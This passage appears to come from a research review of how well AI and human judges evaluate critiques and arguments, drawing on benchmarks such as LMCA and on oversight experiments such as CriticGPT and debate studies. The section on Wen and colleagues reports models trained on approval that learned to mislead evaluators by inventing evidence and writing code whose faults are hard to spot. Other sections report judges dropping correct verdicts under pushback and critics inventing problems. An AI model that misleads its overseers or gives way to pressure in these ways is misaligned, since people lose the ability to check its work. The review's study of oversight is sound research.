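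### Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

Tang and colleagues designed RealCritic to avoid the slow work of labelling critiques. A model reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, then writes a corrected solution. The critique scores 1 if the corrected solution has the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to maths and multiple-choice questions, about half of them correct, so a model that never changed an answer would score about 50%. In other versions of the test, models criticise their own solutions or go through several rounds.

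This is a useful measure because people often want a critique so that they can fix the work. It also exposes critiques that do harm. On two sets of specialised science questions, revisions that turned right answers into wrong ones lowered the models' accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points. The measure also catches some critiques that reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, because a correction based on a misdiagnosis will often fail. For example, a correction would fail if it relied on the critic who blamed Python's comparison of negative numbers for the fault in `largest`.

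But a good revision doesn't require a good critique. The critic who claims that `largest` loses large values might replace the whole loop with Python's built-in `max` function, which would also fix the real fault. When the original answer is correct, a critic can invent a flaw in one of the steps, "repair" it, arrive at the same answer and get full marks. The opposite also happens when a critic finds the real error but makes an arithmetic slip in the correction.

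The larger difficulty is that the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so it may ignore the critique and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues had another model look for critics that solved the problem first or worked around the errors they had identified. Human reviewers found that 98% of a sample of 100 critiques followed the required format, but a critique can follow the format and still have no influence on the answer. Without seeing any proposed solution, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 94.9% of a set of school maths questions and 34.2% of a set of graduate science questions. After criticising and correcting supplied solutions, it scored 84.6% and 30.5%. About half of those solutions were already right, so on the science questions it would have scored higher by leaving them unchanged. Its scores seem to depend at least as much on whether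 it could solve the problems as on how well it could criticise.

A tester who uses revisions can reduce this problem by giving the critiques to a separate, weaker model that can't solve the tasks alone. That model should revise each solution once with the real critique, once with a baseless one and once with none. If the real critique leads to more right answers than the other two conditions, something in its content helped. The tester still needs to label separately whether the critique's central objection is true, because a critique can help by pointing to the right line for the wrong reason.

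## How well AI judges do

The most direct evidence on whether AI models recognise a substantive critique comes from LMCA, the collection of philosophical critiques that experts rated. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues had about forty models rate these critiques and compared their ratings with Emery Cooper's. They measured the difference with the weighted ranking error, which is lower when a model puts fewer critiques of the same position in the wrong order.

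GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had the lowest error, 0.080. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and two small models did no better. Since random ratings put half of all pairs in the wrong order, a judge that got every pair wrong would have an error of about 0.35. Relative to that maximum, GPT-5 got about 23% of the comparisons wrong by this weighted count.

Models that were more capable in general were usually better at judging critiques too. Cooper and colleagues hadn't assumed they would be, since training a model to please its users, or to be wary of questioning accepted ideas, might have made it a worse judge of arguments. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. In ten comparisons between otherwise similar models with and without it, the reasoning version did better six times, worse three times and equally well once.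 The largest difference, 0.015, was smaller than the margin of error on any of the scores. The models without extended reasoning still wrote a short analysis before each rating, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge can do without reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended reasoning mostly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy.

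To see how much room for improvement was left, they compared GPT-5 with other experts, using the same weighted distance between two sets of ratings that they used to measure agreement among raters. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. For two other raters, the distances were 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with her, compared with 0.211 and 0.204 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. The best model in 2025 was therefore clearly further from the main expert than her colleagues were. But all three colleagues had worked on the dataset with her, so an outside expert might have been further away.

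A model can do better than another on one of the two measures and worse on the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques more accurately than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (a ranking error of 0.118 against 0.143), but its scores were further from the expert's (0.375 against 0.318).

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined an enlarged LMCA with two other benchmarks, ACCoRD and DTBench, to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it rates A at least as likely as A and B together. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mainly about situations where others can predict what a model will do or where it interacts with copies of itself. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two for 20% each.

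Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had the highest index score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100 with a margin of error of 2.1. LMCA contributes up to 60 of those points and the other two benchmarks up to 40, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 out of 100 on LMCA itself. Its exact LMCA score can't be worked out from the index alone.

The LMCA part also uses a different measure from the 2025 results. Its score is the correlation with the experts' average ratings that Epoch AI republishes, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling for that score is about 85, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (60% of 85, plus the 40 points from the other benchmarks).

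| Date | Material | Measure | Best model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 856 pairs of LMCA critiques | Ranking error (lower is better) | GPT-5, 0.080 | Random ratings, 0.173 |
| September 2025 | 933 LMCA critiques | Distance from the expert's scores (lower is better) | GPT-5, 0.211 | Other experts, 0.139 to 0.159 on smaller samples |
| August 2026 | Enlarged LMCA and two other benchmarks | Conceptual Reasoning Index (higher is better) | Claude Opus 5, 73.6 | Estimated ceiling, about 91 |

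Even two results on the same measure may not be comparable. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used the distance measure on a subset of human-written critiques. It tested one family of models on 747 critiques, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. That limit cut off most answers from a second family in the middle of the reasoning, so the paper raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for that family, which it tested on only 324 critiques.

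Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. General ability had become a less reliable predictor of index scores. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company.

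### Training a judge on expert ratings

An AI judge usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a rating, and the rating may vary between attempts. Averaging several attempts gives a steadier rating but takes more compute. Written reasoning also makes the judge harder to train, because the experts who rated the LMCA critiques seldom explained their ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a method that avoids both problems.

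The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose internal probabilities they could read. They asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit before producing one, and the researchers averaged the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.1, the average is 7.1, or about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. This takes one pass through the model and gives the same result every time.

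Leaving out the written reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. For Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, the error rose about 30%, from 0.050 to 0.065. Anthropic doesn't reveal that model's probabilities, so the researchers averaged eight direct answers instead. Some written reasoning therefore seems to help a strong judge.

For training, the researchers turned each expert rating into a bell curve over the ten digits:

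*q*ₖ ∝ exp(−(*k* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here *q*ₖ is the target probability for the digit *k*, *μ* is the expert's rating on the digit scale, and *σ* sets the width of the curve. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the model's probability for *k*. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. For a middling critique, the target puts most of the probability on 4 and 5 and very little on 0 or 9.

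The curve penalises near misses less than large ones, which is reasonable because the expert's own rating is uncertain. It also stops the model from matching a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which would have worked if the researchers had trained only on the average digit.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained the model on each training set for three passes. The trained model had a lower error than the untrained one on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models wrote out their reasoning three times for each critique.

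Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert had rated as nearly worthless (0.1 or less). One test set contained 100 of these.

| Nearly worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge, average score | Untrained judge, scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge, scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

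The 29% and 10% represent about 17 and 4 critiques, so the difference has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The averages are at least as worrying. A judge that gives worthless human-written critiques an average of 0.62 is failing on those too, so the way models write can't be the whole explanation.

The fall to 0% probably overstates the improvement. Even when the expert gives a critique full marks, the bell curve puts some of the target on 8 and 7, which pulls the average digit below 9. A judge trained this way will tend to give fewer scores above 0.9 to good and bad critiques alike. This can't explain the fall in ranking error, though, because hedging doesn't affect it.

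### Writing style or selection

The untrained judge overrated model-written critiques in particular, possibly because of their style, because earlier AI judges had selected them, or both. The researchers consider the selection fairly weak because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen.

If the wording was raising the scores, changing it should change them. When the researchers reworded the critiques, the scores barely changed, either before or after training, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. Particular phrases were therefore probably not raising the scores, though rewording can leave tone and length unchanged.

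Translating the critiques into Mandarin removes more of the original style. After three passes through the training data, the results were mixed, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Three passes turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained the model for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they kept some back to monitor progress. The table shows the ranking error on that split.

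| Language of the test critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes, the trained judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, so it can't have been relying much on English phrasing. This is the best evidence that the judge learned something about the arguments from its training, although it comes from a single split. The untrained judge did slightly better in Mandarin than in English, as we would expect if English style had been misleading it, but the difference is small, so this is weaker evidence about why that judge went wrong.

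Another limitation is that Cooper supplied nearly all the ratings for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning her habits, such as how much detail she expects from a refutation. Testing against ratings from experts who didn't supply training ratings would show how much.

Debate speeches provide some further evidence about style. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave human experts' speeches about 4, but Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

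AI judges therefore don't simply prefer machine writing. But the best judges in the experiment rated speeches by GPT-4.1, a much newer and more fluent model, above those by human experts. The judges may have been right, since they were asked whether each text made a good opening speech. Such a speech can be persuasive without being sound, so agreement with people on this task is weaker evidence of good judgment than agreement with LMCA's experts.

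### When someone disputes the verdict

In all these experiments, the judge gives a rating and nobody disputes it. In a longer exchange, the critic or the author of the work may dispute the rating, and the judge must decide whether to change it.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measures how often AI judges change their judgments. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each carried out 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a request was harmful, whether a passage was toxic or whether an AI had written a text. Half the tasks required one of two verdicts, and the other half required a rating from 1 to 5. A rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

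When the researchers asked again with trivial changes to the prompt, only 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. They then challenged each verdict. Scripted challenges over ten turns changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, although the least effective ones changed as few as 2% on one task. A second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91%, depending on the task. This last range appears to include verdicts that changed and later changed back, because at the tenth turn 54.5% of the two-way verdicts and 44.5% of the ratings differed from the original.

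A judge that gives consistent answers can still be easy to persuade to change them. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts when the researchers asked again (2%), but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Across all tasks and kinds of challenge, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers turned on reasoning for only three of the nine models, and those three kept the most verdicts. A high figure also isn't always good, because a judge can keep a wrong verdict.

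Five of the six datasets behind the tasks have correct labels, so we can tell whether a change was for the better. Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of changes were away from the correct label, and under the adaptive model 70% were. These changes reduced accuracy, but they don't show that judges abandon right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. A judge that starts out right 60% of the time and then changes verdicts at random will make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction, because it has more right verdicts to change.

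The researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample for one task, scripted challenges changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the adaptive model changed 70%, about as many as before. They didn't test human judges, so we can't say whether people would have changed fewer verdicts.

Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best predictor of which verdicts would change. The correlation between the judges' agreement and the rate of change averaged 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for whether a single judge repeated its own answer. A tester who can run several judges can therefore use their disagreement as a simple way to find fragile verdicts.

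In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) found a similar contrast in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which compared pairs of chatbot answers. The models' verdicts were highly stable under neutral questioning, but 49% reversed when the researchers argued for the other answer, and the researchers classed 64% of those reversals as harmful. In another test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the model's verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the models favoured the chosen answer no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider. This suggests that the arguments mainly made the verdicts less stable, rather than persuading the models.

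### The same argument, side by side or as a reply

An AI judge that changes its verdict may be responding to the new argument or to the disagreement itself. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tried to separate these influences in *Challenging the Evaluator* by presenting the same argument in two ways.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers then showed each model the reasoning of another model that had chosen a different answer. In one condition, they presented it as a user's reply in the same conversation. In the other, they showed both answers together in a new prompt and asked which was more accurate. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the other answer was right. An ideal judge would never switch from a right answer and always switch from a wrong one. The table gives averages over the eight models.

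| How the model saw the other answer | Switched from a right answer | Switched from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| As a user's reply | 45% | 66% |

The models could tell good challenges from bad ones to some extent in both conditions. The reply mainly made them more willing to switch. If we apply the signal detection formulas to these averages, discrimination (*d′*) falls only from 0.64 to 0.54, but the criterion (*c*) moves from 0.17 (slightly strict) to −0.15 (slightly lenient).

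Models varied widely around these averages. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave up 43% of its right answers in the side-by-side condition and 80% when the same reasoning came as a reply. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that switched more often side by side (46%) than after a reply (38%).

Models were also more likely to adopt the other answer when the reply contained more reasoning. They adopted it 56% of the time when they saw all the reasoning, 43% when they saw about half and 24% when they saw only the answer. But they adopted it 84.5% of the time after a differently phrased reply that also contained no reasoning. A judge's change of mind in conversation may therefore be very weak evidence of the argument's quality.

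The models did respond somewhat to the quality of the reasoning. For 319 of the disagreements, Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both models' reasoning out of 25. When a model switched, the other model's reasoning had scored an average of 0.9 points higher than its own. When it didn't switch, its own reasoning had scored an average of 2.6 points higher.

These challenges improved accuracy overall, whereas those in *Jagged Judges* reduced it. Both results are possible because the effect of a challenge depends on how often the judge was right beforehand. At the rates in the table, seeing both answers side by side improves accuracy only if the judge starts out right less than 64% of the time, and a reply improves it only if the judge starts below 60%. Kim and Khashabi's models started at about 50%, so they gained. A judge that started at 80% would fall to 66% after seeing both answers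 side by side and to 57% after a reply. Judges that accurate may also be harder to sway, so these estimates probably overstate the losses, but accuracy would still fall unless the rates improved considerably.

### Content and form in legal arguments

Difficult legal questions, unlike multiple-choice questions, often have no answer that every expert accepts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied what AI judges respond to in such cases. They took 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave one argument for each side to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning.

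The researchers assigned sides at random, so an advocate that kept winning more than half the time must have won because of its arguments, not the merits of its cases. All 20 judges favoured some advocates over others. On average, the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 90% of the time.

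Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gap between advocates narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

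In a more direct test, two of the advocates each argued against a copy of themselves, and only one copy had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. Its share of wins ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own.

Better content therefore helped, but most of an advocate's advantage remained when both sides had the same points available. We can't attribute all of that remaining advantage to rhetoric, because an advocate can still choose better points from the summary or apply them more carefully to the facts, and a judge should reward that.

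A comparison with human readers was inconclusive. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, not much better than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did. The AI judges therefore seem to have responded to something the graduates didn't value.

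A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano, a small model that the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, was the judge least affected by who wrote the arguments. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments, it reversed 58% of its decisions, about what random choices would produce. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed 11%.

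In another test, the judges first decided each case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision 11% of the time when the new prompt left out its first decision and 55% of the time when the prompt included it, although the argument was the same. For GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning, the rate fell from 17% to 11%, so models differ in whether a reminder of their first decision makes them more or less likely to change it.

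### Why a good ranking score doesn't predict firmness

GPT-5 was the best of about forty models at ranking the LMCA critiques, but it kept the fewest verdicts of the nine models in *Jagged Judges*. The comparison is rough because the tasks and reasoning settings differed. Still, there is good reason to expect that a judge could be strong at one task and weak at the other.

Suppose a judge tends to agree with whatever it reads, which adds 0.3 to its rating of every critique. It then rates a sound objection 0.9 instead of 0.6, and a fabricated one 0.6 instead of 0.3. The ranking error is unaffected, because the increase cancels out when the judge compares the two. But if the judge has approved a piece of work and then reads only the fabricated objection, nothing offsets the extra 0.3, which can be enough to change its verdict.

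Conversation can strengthen this tendency, as it did for most of Kim and Khashabi's models and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the legal experiment. A high LMCA score is therefore a reason to trust a judge to choose between critiques, but not a reason to trust it in an argument with a critic who has been assigned a verdict to argue for and can reply. To test a judge in that kind of argument, a tester needs to challenge both its right and wrong verdicts and count how often it abandons each.

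Kim and Khashabi recommend that anyone who disputes a model's answer start a new session and present both answers for comparison. An objection and the author's reply could be presented the same way. This format reduces the pressure to agree, but it doesn't make the judge good at checking. The models in their experiment still gave up 31% of their right answers when they saw both answers side by side.

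## How well human judges do in oversight experiments

Since 2022, researchers have tested human judges of AI work in two main ways. Some have given people model-written critiques and counted the faults they found. Others have given people arguments or advice and counted how often they reached the right answer. With help, people usually find more faults, but they don't reliably make better decisions.

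### Faults in summaries

Saunders and colleagues found that labellers caught about 50% more faults in summaries when they had a critic's help. Each labeller received a text, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. They listed every fault they could find in the summary, reading only as much of the text as they needed. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, each with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be helpful. Labellers could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied.

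In one example of the task, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a labeller could confirm the critique by reading the last line.

With the critic's help, labellers criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These figures alone don't show that labellers judged the summaries better, because the same thing would have happened if the critic had persuaded them that imaginary faults were real. To check whether the faults were real, Saunders and colleagues included summaries in which a human writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers later checked whether labellers had found the flaw and whether their other objections were valid.

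| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Objections that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid objections per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labellers made more objections with the critic's help, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%, even though their objections were not noticeably less accurate overall. The increase matters little to someone who wants a list of possible improvements, but more to someone who rejects a summary whenever anybody objects to it.

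The conditions also favoured the labellers. The task took at most ten minutes, and they had the text in front of them. The critic had learned by imitating human critiques and got no reward for convincing anyone. Saunders and colleagues point out that it was therefore unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

### Real and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on human ratings and tested it on harder material. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that commented on programs written by ChatGPT. The ratings came from paid contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python.

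The researchers worried that contractors couldn't tell whether an obscure criticism was correct, so they usually had a contractor plant a subtle bug in a program, describe it, and then rank several critiques of that program. The contractor knew about at least one real fault and could see which critiques mentioned it. When the researchers didn't use planted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were worse.

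Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and in more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter critiques, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

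The 63% figure measures how much people liked the critiques, not how often the critiques were right. A description of one known bug helped contractors choose, but they had to assess everything else in the critique themselves. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects such preferences and may make models look better than they are. The natural errors were also ones a person had already caught.

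One of CriticGPT's critiques identifies a real bug but also contains padding. The program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked this by testing whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT objected that files in a folder with a similar name would pass the test, which anyone can confirm with a path like `/safedir2/notes.txt`. But CriticGPT also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else, and ended by insisting that all these issues needed attention.

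Contractors recorded whether each critique contained a nitpick or an invented problem. CriticGPT's critiques had fewer of these problems than ChatGPT's but far more than those by human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

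*score* = *r* + *λn*

where *r* is the rating that another model predicts contractors would give, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 3.0 and one with five comments has 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. A larger bonus therefore finds more bugs and invents more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best. That depends on how long the judge takes to dismiss a false comment and how much damage a missed bug would do.

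Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique did better than this trade-off would suggest. On ChatGPT's own errors, their critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than equally thorough critiques from CriticGPT alone, but more than critiques by reviewers who worked without help.

The rate of invented problems was probably lower because the reviewers deleted some of the bad comments. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often rewrote them or added their own. They could run the program and consult manuals, and they typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique. The lower rate suggests that the deleted comments were the false ones, but we can't be sure.

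Contractors did not clearly reward the teams for this. They preferred the teams' critiques to unaided reviewers' critiques in 60% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's critiques to unaided reviewers' in 63%, a difference within the margin of error. Training a critic on those preferences would therefore do little to discourage it from inventing problems.

Two other experiments tested whether critiques change people's judgments of the work. CriticGPT reviewed answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. Some of the reported problems were surely real, but the only evidence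 for them is the opinion of people who had just read the critique, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to persuasion.

The other experiment had a known right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the critic, an early version that couldn't find the bugs in these programs. If so, contractors were reading objections that missed the real fault, and they had no quick way to tell.

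### Short arguments for assigned answers

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether readers could learn anything from arguments whose writers had been assigned an answer to defend.

Fourteen experienced writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each wrote at most 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations from the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

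The 194 judges hadn't read the stories. They had 90 seconds with the text, enough to read perhaps 400 words, and earned most of their pay from correct answers. Some judges saw only the story. Others also saw both writers' quotations, and clicking on one took them to the passage it came from. A third group saw the story, the quotations and also the arguments.

Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy. Judges who said they had read the quotations did better than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

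One question was what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The writer assigned the wrong answer pointed to his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and quoted a line about how he would have preferred something more tangible. A judge can confirm with one click that the quotation is real. But whether wanting something more useful than a watch counts as humility is a matter of interpretation, and the judge learns from the argument only which interpretation the writer wants them to accept.

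The short time limit makes this a hard test, but it probably doesn't explain the result, because judges in pilot studies did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer answered the other. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

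### When a model trains on approval

The arguments in those experiments didn't help judges, but they did little harm either. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model can make judges worse if its training rewards it for winning approval, even though nobody told their models to mislead anyone.

In one task, a model answered a question about a story and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had access to the story and were given three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

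The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward that imitated users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a similar reward for the programming model, so they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had typically run two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

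The table compares evaluators' decisions before and after this training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
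| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance, and many of those who accepted wrong answers did so confidently.

The story model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

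The programming result is especially instructive because these evaluators could run the code. But running a program is much less useful without a specific fault to test for. Someone testing `largest` might try 3, 1, 2 and then 5, 8, get the right answer both times, and think the function works. It fails only if every number is negative, which the tester has to think to try. A critic who names the list −3, −1 gives the tester an input that exposes the fault.

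The models were small by current standards, and evaluators would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers if they'd had more time, but Wen and colleagues trained the models with ordinary methods.

### Advice from a model that is usually right

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged models that were often wrong. People may be less careful with a system they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, starting with an earlier experiment that had seemed encouraging.

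In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This looked like evidence that people could question a model and catch its mistakes. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations, about questions of factual knowledge, they found that people did best when they sent no messages. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one.

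Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose, for example, that a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the others. By deferring to the model on the other 60%, the person gets another 42% of all the questions right, for a total of 82%. That is better than the model alone, even if the person never finds a mistake by reading what the model wrote. On questions too hard for the person, accuracy falls back to the model's 70%, and those are the questions where a human overseer is most needed.

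The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people also ask more about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where people had no prior knowledge to rely on.

They then ran two experiments on questions with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Half of them also saw a model-written argument for each answer.

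In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Next, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

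| Experiment | Help that people received | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Conversation with the model | 69% | 75% |
| Preliminary | Conversation and an argument for each answer | 73% | 75% |
| Main | The model's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| Main | The same, with research questions from the model | 73% | 75% |

The 69% is significantly below the model's own accuracy, but the 73% for people who also saw the arguments is not. In the main experiment, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The freelancers spent about 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and would have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

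The judges had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. After their research, they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but they still moved towards it. The research questions made people more cautious only when GPT-4 was right, though the questions were meant to do so when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some increase would be reasonable without bias. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become 80% confident, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. The participants' explanations are better evidence of bias than the increase itself. One found nothing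 that disputed GPT-4's answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," which is more certainty than 20 minutes of reading about surgery can justify.

The research questions were also rather poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 answered wrongly, subject experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even good ones could take a long time to follow up. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what people could do with a critic that told them exactly what was wrong.

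### What the judges could check

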